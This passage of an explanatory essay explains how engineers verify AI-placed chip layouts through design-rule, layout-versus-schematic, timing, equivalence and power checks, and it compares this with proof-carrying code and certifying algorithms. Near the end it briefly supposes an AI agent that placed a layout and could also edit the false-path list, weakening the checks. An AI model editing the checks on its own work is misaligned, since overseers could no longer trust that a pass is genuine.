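# Checking a machine-made chip layout without knowing the reasons behind it

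## What a chip layout is and how a placer makes one

A chip layout is the complete geometric plan of an integrated circuit. It gives the shape and position of every component and wire, layer by layer, and the factory works directly from it. A large processor has billions of transistors, so software draws nearly all of the layout under engineers' direction. Placing the biggest blocks stayed largely manual for longer than the other tasks. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that places these blocks. Google has used it on its own processors and now calls it AlphaChip.

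The network outputs positions without explaining them, so an engineer who receives the layout has nobody to ask why a particular memory sits in the top left corner. How much this matters depends on what the engineer can check without knowing the reason, which in turn depends on what a layout contains and how a placer makes one.

### From code to mask file

Engineers start a design by writing code that describes what the circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. This level of description is called register-transfer level, or RTL. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them, but not their positions. Most of the components are standard cells, which are small logic elements from a library, such as NAND and NOR gates. The rest are macros, which are large blocks of fixed shape, usually memories. A typical netlist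 has hundreds of macros and millions of standard cells.

Placement gives each component on the list a position on the chip. A "placer" here means whatever chooses the positions, whether a person, a classical algorithm or a trained model. The macros usually go first, because they are big, their shapes are fixed, and the standard cells have to fit in the space they leave. Software then builds the grid of wires that supplies power and sets the standard cells in rows around the macros. Clock-tree synthesis then adds the branching network that delivers the clock signal to all the storage elements at nearly the same moment. A router draws the remaining wires across a stack of metal layers, and a last round of optimization resizes cells and adds amplifying buffers where signals arrive late. Once the layout has passed a set of checks known as signoff, the software writes out the mask file, which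 holds the exact shapes for every layer. Engineers call the handover of this file the tape-out.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) compared placers in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* by running designs through this sequence in commercial tools, as far as the finished wiring. Their test cases include Ariane, an open-source processor core with 133 macros and roughly 100,000 standard cells, and MemPool Group, which has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million cells.

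### What the positions of macros change

Placement affects wire length most directly. It determines the circuit's "spatial embedding", and through that its parasitics, the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires (Kahng, 2021, *Advancing Placement*). A longer wire has more of both, so signals take longer to cross it and use more power.

No wires exist yet when a placer is at work, so it has to estimate. The usual estimate is half-perimeter wirelength. For each net (a set of pins that one wire must join), draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins, and add its width to its height:

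HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

A net with pins at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9) fits in a rectangle 5 wide and 6 high, so its estimated length is 5 + 6 = 11. The sum over all nets is a crude estimate of the layout's total wire length. Mirhoseini and colleagues use a slight variant that adds 1 to both the width and the height and corrects for the number of pins.

Congestion depends on where the wires need to run. Each patch of the chip has room for a limited number of wires, and demand beyond that number is called overflow. Two macros with a narrow channel between them can cause overflow even when the chip has plenty of free area elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (Nova-Silicon Team, 2026) describes an industrial design whose 99 macros fill 71.1% of an L-shaped region. The largest macro has about 121 times the area of the smallest, and more than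 230,000 other components have to fit in the remaining space. Layouts of this design with similar overall utilization had very different local congestion.

Timing also matters, because each signal has to arrive before its deadline in the clock cycle. The margin by which it does so is its slack, and negative slack means the signal is late. Engineers usually quote the worst negative slack and the total negative slack. Mirhoseini and colleagues judged that a placement could not be rescued later in the design flow if its worst signal was late by well over 150 picoseconds, or if its congestion was over 1%.

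Improving one of these quantities can make another worse. Packing everything close together shortens the wires but congests the routing. Kahng calls the balancing of objectives "still very much an art". It is also slow. A human designer could wait up to 72 hours for the tools to evaluate one macro placement, then revise it and repeat the process for months.

### How AlphaChip chooses positions

A wait of days per placement is hopeless for a system that learns by trial and needs tens of thousands of trials. AlphaChip therefore trains on a proxy cost, a quick estimate of layout quality that stands in for the slow final measurement. In the 2021 paper it is

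proxy cost = wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density

where density measures how full the patches of the chip are. Timing and power do not appear in the formula. Mirhoseini and colleagues relied on the fact that wire length correlates with both.

Software divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest. For each macro in turn, the network receives the netlist, the partial layout and the current macro's identity, and outputs a probability for every grid cell. The software rules out grid cells where the macro would overlap another or overfill the area, then draws one of the rest at random according to the probabilities. After placing all the macros, the software positions clusters of standard cells using a rough physical model that treats wires as springs, and then computes the proxy cost. The reward is zero for every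 step except the last, where it is the negative of this cost. Training adjusts the network so that placements with a higher reward become more likely.

For the real layout, the macros stay where the network put them and a commercial tool places the individual standard cells.

The network outputs a table of probabilities, and the coordinates come from that table. A companion network estimates the reward to expect from a partial layout, but this estimate doesn't explain why one corner is better than another. People do find patterns afterwards. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the trained network tends to put macros near the edges and leave an open space in the middle for the standard cells, which keeps the wires between the two short without much congestion. In slides from 2021, they compared a machine's layout of one block with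 a human expert's and described the machine's as "smoother, rounder". The explanation for the open middle is sensible, but people supplied it after looking at the result, and it accounts only for the general shape. It doesn't explain why a particular memory ended up in the corner instead of its neighbour.

### Older placers give no reasons either

Simulated annealing, a standard method since the 1980s, starts from a complete arrangement and makes random trial moves, such as swapping two macros or shifting or flipping one. It scores each arrangement, with lower scores being better, and keeps any move that lowers the score. If a move raises the score by Δ, the method usually keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Cheng and colleagues started at T = 0.005, where a move that raises the score by 0.001 has an 82% chance of being kept. By the time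 T has dropped to 0.0001, the chance is below 1 in 20,000. The search can therefore escape poor arrangements early in the run and settle on one as T falls.

An engineer could log every step of this process, but the log wouldn't explain the layout. With the settings that Cheng and colleagues used for Ariane, the placer does 80 runs in parallel, each making about 48 million trial moves, and at intervals it copies the best arrangements over the others. For any given macro, the log would show that a random move put it where it is and that no later surviving move took it away.

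Layouts from analytical placers are somewhat easier to explain. RePlAce, which the 2021 paper compared with its own method, treats components as electric charges and spreads them out along the slope of a smooth cost function, so an engineer can at least calculate which forces act on a macro in the final arrangement. But Kahng notes that placement tools become "noisy and chaotic" when users push them to their limits, so that a very small change in the input can produce a very large change in the layout. Knowing the forces does little to explain a macro's position if a trivial edit to the netlist could have sent it somewhere else.

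A human designer can give reasons for a layout, and some are good, such as putting a memory on one side because it feeds a port there. But after a designer has spent months revising a layout against a tool's reports, many macros must also be where they are only because the tool reported good results. The share of choices made without stated reasons is probably larger in other parts of chip design. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, describes the design of radio-frequency chips as a hand-crafted "dark art" that takes years to master. A learned placer gives fewer reasons than an expert does, but the expert could never explain every position.

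### What "opaque" means here

Talk of "black box" designs runs together several complaints that have different remedies.

Sometimes outsiders cannot inspect the design at all. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared placers on five blocks of the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's in-house AI chip, but withheld the details of those blocks as confidential, so readers of the paper cannot examine the layouts, though Google's engineers can.

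Cheng and colleagues report that neither the data nor the code of the 2021 work was fully available as of November 2025. Google had published the routines for the proxy cost and the spring model only as a compiled program, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer them. These gaps make the experiment harder to repeat, but anyone who has a layout can still examine it.

A design has an opaque rationale when there is no usable account of why it is as it is, although the design itself is fully visible. Engineers who have to approve a machine-made layout are in this position. They have the netlist, the factory's rules and the coordinates of every shape, but not the reasons for the layout. Publishing the network would not supply those reasons either. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of a trained copy in 2024, so anyone with the hardware can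 load it and watch it place macros one by one, but they will only see more probabilities.

### How common machine-made placement is

Automatic placement is routine for standard cells, since nobody arranges millions of them by hand. Automatic macro placement is also an ordinary commercial product. Cadence, a major seller of chip-design software, has included a macro placer in its layout tool since the 2019 versions. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip layouts had gone into three successive TPU generations and Google's Axion processors, and that the chip company MediaTek had extended the method for its own use. Cadence's competitor Synopsys (2023) counted 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai, a design tool based on reinforcement learning. By April 2026 Synopsys (2026) was promoting AI-powered design flows for the manufacturer TSMC's advanced processes, including an AI agent that assists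 with runs of its layout software. These are companies describing their own products, and a count of tape-outs doesn't measure how much of each layout the learned part decided.

General-purpose AI agents are newer to this work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimized circuits used in its Jalapeño chip, though this did not involve placing macros. Agents that attempt the whole route from specification to layout still fail more often than they succeed. Wong (2026), in *IC-Atlas*, tested six of them, and 25.0% of their final digital designs passed independent functional and physical checks. The Nova-Silicon Team used its own formula to score floorplans of the L-shaped industrial design out of 100. An engineer's earlier floorplan scored 91.88, the best machine-made one, from the team's own specialized system, scored 81.09, and the best from a general-purpose agent scored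 64.75.

An engineer who has one of these layouts without the reasons behind it needs to find out whether it is correct, meaning only that it implements the intended circuit, obeys the factory's rules and meets its timing requirements. The engineer also needs to find out whether it is the best layout for that circuit, or at least better than the one another placer would have made.

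## What each signoff check establishes

Signoff consists of several programs that engineers run on a finished layout. Each program reads certain files, makes a comparison, and returns either a pass or a list of violations. None of them takes as input who or what did the placement.

| Check | Takes in | Compares | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-rule check (DRC) | Layout, factory's rule file | Shapes with geometric limits | Rule match |
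| Layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) | Layout, extraction rules, final netlist | The circuit in the layout with the circuit in the netlist | Rule-based extraction, then an exact match |
| Static timing analysis | Final netlist, wire resistance and capacitance, cell library, clock constraints | Arrival times with deadlines | Calculation on a physical model |
| Equivalence checking | Two versions of the circuit | Their outputs for every possible input | Proof |
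| Power checks | Power grid, estimated currents, limits | Voltages and currents with limits | Calculation on a physical model |

Many of the figures below come from Silicon Sprint's *Module 4*, a public tutorial that takes a small encryption circuit through signoff with open-source tools. The circuit has a clock period of 25 nanoseconds and about 135,000 cells, 97,000 of which only fill the gaps between the others.

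### Design rules

A factory can't print arbitrarily thin wires, and wires that are too close together may merge. The factory therefore publishes geometric rules for its process, and a design-rule check (DRC) measures every shape in the layout against them. IHP, a German research institute that makes chips, gives the rules for a 130-nanometre process in *Main DRC rules*. Under these rules, a wire on the lowest metal layer must be at least 0.16 micrometres wide and at least 0.18 micrometres from its neighbours. Where a contact reaches down to a transistor, an enclosure rule requires the transistor's silicon to extend at least 0.07 micrometres beyond the contact, so that a slight misalignment between layers doesn't break the connection. Density rules require the lowest metal to cover between 35% and 60% of the chip, because the factory polishes each layer flat and uneven coverage leaves defects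 in the surface.

The minimum gap between two shapes can depend on their size. Suppose two wires on the lowest metal layer run side by side for 5 micrometres with a gap of 0.20 micrometres. They pass if both are 0.20 micrometres wide, because the gap is larger than the 0.18 minimum. They fail if one of them is 0.40 micrometres wide, because IHP requires a gap of 0.22 when either wire is wider than 0.3 and they run in parallel for more than 1.0. The program needs only the coordinates of the two rectangles and three numbers from the rule file to apply this rule.

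Some rules guard against damage during manufacture. The factory builds a chip from the bottom up, so for a while a long wire may connect to a transistor's gate at one end and nothing at the other. Such a wire collects electric charge, which can puncture the thin insulating layer under the gate. IHP limits the metal area to 200 times the area of the connected gate, or 20,000 times if the designer adds a protective diode. Components that are far apart need long wires, so placement affects how often this problem arises. The encryption block contains 959 cells that serve only to prevent this damage.

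The command in IHP's *Precheck (Minimal) DRC rules* specifies only the layout file and the set of rules to apply. The minimal set is meant to reject unacceptable layouts before tape-out. A full run on a large modern design can take up to a week, according to Lienig and Scheible's *Fundamentals of Layout Design for Electronic Circuits* (2020).

Passing the design rule check means that every shape is within the factory's published limits. The factory sets these limits with some margin because a simple rule can't describe exactly what the process can print. With this margin, the factory can probably make a layout that passes, but the check also rejects some harmless shapes. Lienig and Scheible call such a rejection a false error, and an engineer who knows the process well may ignore it. Designers occasionally break a rule on purpose to fit more into the space, and accept that more chips will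 be defective.

A layout can pass every geometric rule and still contain the wrong circuit. If a designer deletes a wire, the remaining shapes may all be wide enough and far enough apart.

### Matching the layout to the netlist

The layout-versus-schematic check extracts a circuit from the shapes in the layout and compares it with the netlist. Extraction needs a file that defines how the layers connect, which combinations of shapes form a component, and which dimensions determine the component's electrical properties. For example, a transistor exists wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses a region of active silicon, and the size of the crossing determines the transistor's dimensions. Metal shapes that touch on the same layer belong to one net, as do shapes on different layers joined by a vertical connection.

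*Layout vs. Schematic (LVS) Overview*, in the documentation of the open-source layout tool KLayout, describes this extraction as working "purely from the polygons of the layout". A designer's labels on the layout can help with debugging, but the program doesn't need them. Lienig and Scheible explain that the program should rebuild each cell from polygons, even though looking it up in the library would save a lot of work, because with a lookup a mistake in the library would appear in both netlists, and the two would match.

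The program now has two lists of components and connections, usually with different names for the same things. It treats each list as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and tries to pair each component and net in one list with exactly one in the other so that every connection is preserved.

An inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, shows how this is possible without names. It has two transistors and four nets: input, output, supply and ground. Only the input net connects to the gates of both transistors, and only the output net connects to a current-carrying terminal of both. The supply connects to the p-type transistor and ground to the n-type one, so each net can be identified by its connections. If a missing contact cuts one gate off from the input, the extracted circuit has five nets instead of four, and the two circuits can't be matched.

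In a large circuit, the program described in KLayout's *LVS Compare* begins with the nets that have only one possible partner, and each pair helps it identify others nearby. It has to guess only in highly symmetric parts, such as clock trees, where several nets have identical surroundings. There it tries one pairing, continues, and goes back to try another if it reaches a contradiction.

Because names are ignored, a layout can pass the comparison even if it connects the right circuit to the wrong pads, the chip's connections to the outside world. KLayout has a separate command that compares the pad names. The engineer can also set tolerances for component values, such as 1% for a transistor's length, since the drawing grid doesn't always allow the exact value.

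For the encryption block, the comparison ended with the line "Circuits match uniquely". Silicon Sprint interprets this as confirming the connections of all 27,332 or more nets. Other factories' versions of the check take similar inputs. For example, FOSS EDA Tools' *LVS Documentation* covers a script for a GlobalFoundries process that takes a layout file, a netlist and a few process settings, such as the number of metal layers.

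### Resistance and capacitance of the wires

A layout with the right connections can still be too slow because of its wires' resistance and capacitance. Parasitic extraction calculates these values for every wire from the finished shapes and passes them to the timing program. The values depend on the wire's width, layer and neighbours as well as its length.

*Achieving Timing Closure*, a guide to the open-source layout system LibreLane, gives figures for another 130-nanometre process. On the first metal layer, each micrometre of wire adds 0.893 ohms and 0.145 femtofarads, so a 100-micrometre wire has a resistance of about 89 ohms and a capacitance of 14.5 femtofarads. On the third metal layer, the same length has a resistance of about 16 ohms, so resistance depends on the layer the router chooses as well as on where the placer puts the cells. Each step between layers adds a little more resistance.

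For the encryption block, the extraction program divided the wires into 161,601 segments. It also calculated the capacitance between neighbouring wires, since a change in one wire's signal can disturb or delay the signal in the other. Solving the equations for the electric field around the wires is the most accurate method, but Lienig and Scheible note that it is feasible only for small pieces of a layout. For a whole chip, the programs match the wires to known patterns, which introduces some error.

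### Setup and hold checks

Most digital circuits store values in registers, which capture new values when the clock ticks. After a tick, a signal leaves one register, travels through logic and wires, and has to reach the next register shortly before the following tick. "Shortly before" is the setup time, which the receiving register needs in order to capture the value reliably. Static timing analysis calculates the slack of each path:

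setup slack = clock period + clock skew − setup time − (register delay + logic delay + wire delay)

The register delay is the time a register takes to output a new value after a clock tick. Clock skew is how much later the tick reaches the receiving register than the sending one, so positive skew gives the signal more time. Altera, which makes programmable chips, uses a formula with a separate clock delay for each register in its timing tool, but the result is the same. In slides for the textbook *VLSI Physical Design*, Lienig subtracts skew instead of adding it, which is safer as long as nobody knows which register will get the tick first.

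Here is an invented example with no skew. The clock period is 1.30 nanoseconds, the setup time 0.05, the register delay 0.08, the logic delay 0.90 and the wire delay 0.20:

1.30 − 0.05 − (0.08 + 0.90 + 0.20) = +0.07 ns

The path passes. Now a placer moves a macro, the wire has to take a longer route, and its delay rises to 0.35:

1.30 − 0.05 − (0.08 + 0.90 + 0.35) = −0.08 ns

The path fails, and it would fail by the same amount if an engineer had moved the macro. Slowing the clock to a period of 1.38 nanoseconds would bring the slack to zero, but the chip would then run at about 725 megahertz instead of 769. A later tool might instead save the 0.08 nanoseconds by using stronger cells or adding a buffer to the long wire.

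The value in a register also has to stay still for a moment after the tick while the register captures it. This moment is the hold time. If the next value arrives too quickly from the previous register, it can overwrite the old one. The hold check therefore uses the fastest route between the registers:

hold slack = register delay + logic delay + wire delay − hold time − clock skew

Suppose two registers sit side by side with no logic between them. The register delay is 0.08 nanoseconds, the wire delay 0.02, the hold time 0.03 and the skew 0.10. The hold slack is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.03 nanoseconds. The clock period doesn't appear in this formula, so a chip with this violation is faulty at any clock speed, while one that misses a setup deadline may still work at a lower speed. The usual repair is to delay the signal. A buffer that adds 0.05 nanoseconds would bring the slack to +0.02.

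### Covering every path and condition

A chip has far too many paths to list one by one. In some circuits, such as multipliers, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of gates. Static timing analysis avoids this problem by keeping only the latest arrival time at each point:

arrival(v) = the largest value of arrival(u) + delay(u, v), over all points u that feed v

One forward pass through the logic gives the latest time a signal can arrive at each point. A second pass, backwards from the deadlines, gives the latest time each point could change without causing a failure. The slack at a point is the second time minus the first. In Lienig's example of a circuit with four gates, the last signal reaches the output at 5.85 time units, but the deadline is 5.5. The slack is −0.35 at the output and at every other point on the slowest path, so an engineer can trace that value back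 from the output to find the delays that caused the failure.

The timing analysis assumes that any gate might switch, so it covers all possible inputs at once, but it can also report paths that no signal ever takes. For example, a path might run through two selector switches that the circuit never sets to the required positions at the same time. Engineers list these false paths in the constraint file, and the program skips them. If someone lists a real path by mistake, the program won't check its timing.

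Delays also depend on the chip's temperature, its supply voltage, and the speed of its transistors, which varies with manufacturing. Engineers repeat the analysis for several combinations of conditions, called corners. Silicon Sprint used nine for the encryption block, combining three estimates of the wires' resistance and capacitance with three sets of operating conditions. These conditions ranged from slow transistors at 100 °C and 1.60 volts to fast ones at −40 °C and 1.95 volts. The smallest setup slack, 0.97 nanoseconds, was in a slow corner, while the fast corners all had more than 9 nanoseconds of setup slack. The smallest hold slack, 0.098 nanoseconds, was in a fast corner, so an engineer who checked only the slow corners or only the fast ones would have missed the tightest paths for either hold or setup.

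The worst corner can be hard to identify. Kahng points out in *New Game, New Goal Posts* (2015) that heat slows a gate at high supply voltages but speeds it up at low ones, so near the crossover engineers have to check both hot and cold. Voltage also affects gates more than wires. In 20-nanometre chips, raising the supply from 0.7 to 1.2 volts might halve a gate's delay but cut a wire's by only about 2%. A path that is mostly wire may therefore be the slowest path at high voltage but not at low voltage. Engineers already had to check complex chips of that time in hundreds of combinations of corners and operating modes.

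Static timing analysis requires many inputs. OpenROAD's *Parallax Static Timing Analyzer*, the documentation of an open-source program, lists the netlist, the cell library, the timing constraints, and files for delays, parasitics and switching activity. The placer affects the result only through its effect on the wires and cells.

### Checking that the logic is unchanged

The logic needs to be checked again after placement. The placer only moves components, which doesn't change what they compute, but the optimization tools that run afterwards change the netlist. They resize cells, add buffers, and sometimes rearrange the gates on a slow path. A poor placement leaves more signals late, so it leads to more of these repairs.

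The encryption block needed some of these repairs after routing. In its worst corner, signals changed too slowly at 15 pins, and 4 outputs had too much capacitance to drive. The smallest hold slack, 0.098 nanoseconds, was also uncomfortably small for a block going into a larger chip. The tutorial inserted 14 buffers and rerouted the affected wires. This raised the smallest hold slack to 0.132 nanoseconds and reduced the slow-signal and capacitance violations from 19 to 3. Silicon Sprint accepted the remaining three and went on to the physical checks. LibreLane also treats such violations as tolerable if setup and hold both pass.

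The layout-versus-schematic check couldn't have caught a mistake in the choice of these buffers, because it compares the layout with the final netlist, and the buffers are in both. If a tool had put in an inverter instead of a buffer, the inverter would also have been in both, and they would still have matched. Signoff therefore also needs equivalence checking, which compares the final netlist with an earlier version of the design.

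The checker feeds the same inputs to both versions and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ. It then combines the results with an OR gate. The combined circuit is called a miter, and Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, write its output as

z = (y₁ ⊕ y₁′) ∨ (y₂ ⊕ y₂′) ∨ … ∨ (yₘ ⊕ yₘ′)

where y₁ to yₘ are the outputs of one version, y₁′ to yₘ′ are those of the other, ⊕ is XOR and ∨ is OR. The output z is 1 exactly when the two versions disagree about at least one output. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input that makes z equal to 1. If there is none, the versions are equivalent.

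Suppose the original circuit is a single AND gate with inputs a and b, so its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The new version has a NAND gate, which gives the opposite of AND, followed by an inverter. The question is whether the two outputs can ever differ.

- Suppose the AND gate gives 1. Then a and b are both 1, so the NAND gate gives 0 and the inverter gives 1. The outputs agree.
- Suppose the AND gate gives 0. For the outputs to differ, the inverter would have to give 1. The NAND gate would then have to give 0, which happens only when a and b are both 1. But in that case the AND gate would give 1, which contradicts the assumption.

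So z can never be 1. Now suppose a faulty tool had used a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0, instead of the NAND gate. With a = 1 and b = 0, the AND gate gives 0. The NOR gate also gives 0, but the inverter turns this into 1. The solver would return this input as a counterexample, and an engineer could confirm the fault by trying it on both circuits.

With two inputs, trying all four combinations would be just as easy, but this soon becomes impossible for larger circuits. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and Lienig and Scheible cite a calculation that trying them all at 100 million per second would take 5,849 years. A solver can rule out huge numbers of combinations with one deduction, as the argument about the AND gate ruled out a few. Real chips also contain registers, so equivalence checkers usually pair the registers of the two versions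 and compare the logic between registers.

When the solver finds that z can never be 1, it can record the proof as a chain of small steps. Each step takes two earlier statements of the form "x or A" and "not x or B" and derives "A or B". If the chain ends in a contradiction, no input can make the circuits differ. Another program can check every step without repeating the search. Shen and colleagues built a protocol that lets a seller convince a buyer that a secret circuit matches a public specification. The buyer learns the number of gates and the size of the proof, but doesn't see the circuit.

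The solver may also run out of time. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common causes. Heavy restructuring leaves few points where the two versions obviously correspond, so the solver can't shrink the problem by merging equal parts. Arithmetic and encryption circuits also contain many XOR gates, and the output of a chain of XOR gates can't be determined until every input is known. With one hour per case, the solver CaDiCaL settled 1,530 test cases in the usual form and 1,723 after the researchers regrouped the gates to line up the two versions and make the XOR relations explicit. The specialized solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) return "unknown" when their limited search fails, and an engineer can't count that as a pass.

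Changes made during layout should usually be easier to check. Resizing a cell or inserting a buffer leaves nearly all the surrounding logic unchanged, so the checker has plenty of matching points. Comparing the original RTL code with the first netlist is harder because synthesis restructures the logic much more.

Equivalence checking and the layout-versus-schematic check together connect the finished layout to the RTL, the code the engineers wrote. Equivalence checking shows that the first netlist computes the same function as the RTL, and that the final netlist does too, by comparing it with the first. The layout-versus-schematic check shows that the layout implements the final netlist.

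### Voltage drop and electromigration

The timing calculation assumes that every cell gets enough voltage. The power grid's wires have resistance, so some voltage is lost on the way, and cells that receive less run more slowly. Engineers call this loss the IR drop, because it equals the current I times the resistance R. Current returning from the cells also raises the ground voltage above zero. The IR drop check calculates both effects throughout the grid and compares the worst values with a limit.

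In the encryption block, the worst drop in supply voltage was 0.81 millivolts out of 1.60 volts, or 0.05%. Silicon Sprint gives the usual limit as 2–5%. The block passed easily because it uses less than 20 milliwatts. The check is harder to pass when a placement puts many busy cells in an area with few power wires.

Electromigration is a slower failure, in which a strong current pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks or touches another. The check compares the current in each wire with the highest current that wire can sustain for the chip's intended lifetime. Both checks depend on estimates of how often each part of the circuit will switch. If software keeps one part busier than the engineers assumed, the currents there will be higher than calculated.

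### How exact a pass is

Equivalence checking gives the firmest result, because a completed proof covers every input and has no measurement error. The matching step of the layout-versus-schematic check is nearly as strict, apart from any tolerances the engineer has set. But the extraction step before it relies on the rule file to define what forms a transistor, and a mistake in that file could produce a match with the wrong circuit. A design-rule check is exact about the drawn shapes, so a gap of 0.179 micrometres fails a limit of 0.18, but the limit is the factory's approximation of what the process can print.

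Any of these programs can also have bugs, so engineers sometimes run two that do the same job. Silicon Sprint converted the encryption block to the factory's file format with two programs, compared the results layer by layer, and found no differences. It also checked the design rules with both, because each program covers a somewhat different part of the rule set.

Running a second program helps less with timing and power, where much of the uncertainty is in the physical model. A slack of +0.07 nanoseconds is reassuring only if the errors in all the delays add up to less than that. Engineers therefore require extra slack at each corner to cover effects that the model leaves out. Kahng describes these fixed margins as an attempt to "model what cannot be modeled". A larger margin makes a pass more trustworthy, but the chip then has to be slower, larger or more power-hungry. Companies that compete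 on these measures have a reason to keep the margin small.

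## Why the checks need no account of how the layout was made

An engineer who approves a layout because it passed signoff is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The reference and the rules state everything that the chip needs.
2. A layout that passes the checks meets the reference and the rules.
3. The result of a check depends on the layout and the reference files, not on the placer.
4. The model of the chip that the checks use matches the chip that the factory makes.

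Therefore a layout that passes is acceptable, whatever its origin.

The reference here is the RTL code with its timing constraints, and the rules are the factory's geometric and electrical limits.

The conclusion follows from the premises without any reference to the placer. Any layout that passes meets the reference and the rules (premise 2), at least in the checks' model, where a wire is just a resistance and some capacitances. The real chip behaves like the model (premise 4), so it meets them too, and it needs nothing else (premise 1).

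Premise 3 supports premise 2. Much of the confidence in signoff comes from experience with earlier chips, which passed and then worked. Identical layouts get identical results, whoever or whatever made them, so the use of a neural network is not in itself a reason to discount that experience. A new placer might still produce unusual shapes that expose an old bug in the checking program. Premise 2 would then be false, but it would also be false if a person had drawn the same shapes.

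Since the argument is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Suppose an engineer is uneasy because nobody knows why a memory sits in the top left corner. Perhaps the corner will overheat and nobody set a temperature limit, which would make premise 1 false. If there is a limit but the heat calculation is too crude, the problem is premise 4. If an AI agent placed the memory and could also edit the list of false paths, premise 3 is in doubt. All of these problems can occur in practice, but a written reason for the memory's position wouldn't fix any of them.

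The argument also doesn't imply that a layout that fails the checks is bad. Some are fine, such as those that fail only because a design-rule check reports a false error.

### Checking the product or the process

Signoff checks the finished layout. An engineer could instead check the process that made it, by studying the placer's code, training or past results to see whether the placer is reliable.

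Suppose a placer has made 1,000 layouts and 990 of them were sound. That record is a good reason to use the placer again, but the engineer has to approve one particular layout, which may be a bad one. Signoff examines that layout directly, so a pass would mean the same even if only 10 of the 1,000 had been sound.

Evidence about a process also goes out of date when the process changes. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) discusses this problem for compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. A proof that a compiler always translates correctly is very hard to produce, and even a minor revision means doing it again, so the proof tends to discourage changes to the compiler. The problem would be worse for a learned placer, because every round of training changes the placer. A check on the layout itself doesn't need revising when the placer changes.

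The disadvantage is that engineers have to repeat the check for every layout, and a full design-rule run can take days. Product checks also can't guarantee that the placer will ever produce a layout that passes. A company deciding whether to buy a placer will therefore also want to know its track record.

### Three versions of the idea in computer science

Computer scientists developed the same approach for untrusted software. Some applications, for example, run faster if the kernel, the core of an operating system, runs part of their code. But the kernel has access to all of a computer's memory, so faulty or malicious code could then overwrite anything in it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed what they called proof-carrying code, in which the kernel's designers publish a safety policy and accept code from anyone who supplies a formal proof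 that the code obeys it.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each running program. An entry has a tag and a data word. A program may install code that reads both parts of its own entry, but the code may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose someone submits code that reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. The method works backwards through the code to find what has to be true for it to run safely:

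- The last step is safe if the data word is writable.
- Because of the test before it, this needs to hold only when the tag is not zero.
- The first step is safe if the tag is readable.

The code is therefore safe if the tag is readable and, whenever the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. The policy guarantees both conditions, so the proof is very short. Without the test, the data word would have to be writable every time, which the policy doesn't guarantee, so the author couldn't supply a valid proof.

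Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then needed no safety checks while it ran. If someone altered a filter on its way to the kernel, the change could go undetected only if the filter still obeyed the policy. The proof doesn't show that the filter selects the right messages, because the policy covers only how the filter uses memory.

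Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of producing the proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. A placer doesn't supply a proof with its layout, so signoff is more like translation validation, which Pnueli and colleagues proposed for compilers. After each run of the compiler, an analysis program compares the source code with the translated code "independently of how the output is generated from the input". If the two match, it writes a proof, which a second, much simpler program checks. If they don't, it produces a case in which they behave differently. Equivalence checking for circuits works in much the same way.

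Pnueli and colleagues applied the method to a compiler for SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continually to their surroundings. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied it to the widely used GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each stage of compilation. An optimizer could in principle output a record of its changes for the validator to use. Necula's validator did not need such a record because it inferred the changes using a few rules of thumb.

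The third version applies to algorithms in general. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) recommend that a program return a certificate with every answer, which is extra evidence that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. One of their examples is deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured red or green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so the user can't tell whether a bug affected the answer. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring, which is easy to check.

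If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of links. In a loop of three points A, B and C, if A is red then B must be green and C red. But C is also linked to A, so the colouring fails. The user can follow this without knowing how the program found the loop, or that every graph without a valid colouring contains one.

McConnell and colleagues write that the algorithm itself "may be beyond the competence of the user to understand". In slides also called *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn adds that the algorithm's owner could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. But the user must understand why the certificate proves the answer. Similarly, an engineer at signoff needs to know why matching netlists and positive slack are good evidence, but not why the placer chose the corner.

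Mehlhorn and Näher adopted certifying algorithms as a design principle after finding an ordinary bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. The bug was in the code that tests whether a graph can be drawn flat without crossing links. For some problems, a certificate can also prove that an answer is the best possible, but this is much harder for chip layouts.

### A worked case: the register allocator in CompCert

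CompCert is a C compiler intended for critical embedded systems, and its developers have proved mathematically that it translates correctly. One of a compiler's tasks, register allocation, resembles placement. A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage locations that its instructions work on. The register allocator decides which variable goes in which register at each point in the program. When it runs out of registers, it moves values to slower memory, which is called spilling. Good allocators use elaborate heuristics that are hard to prove correct.

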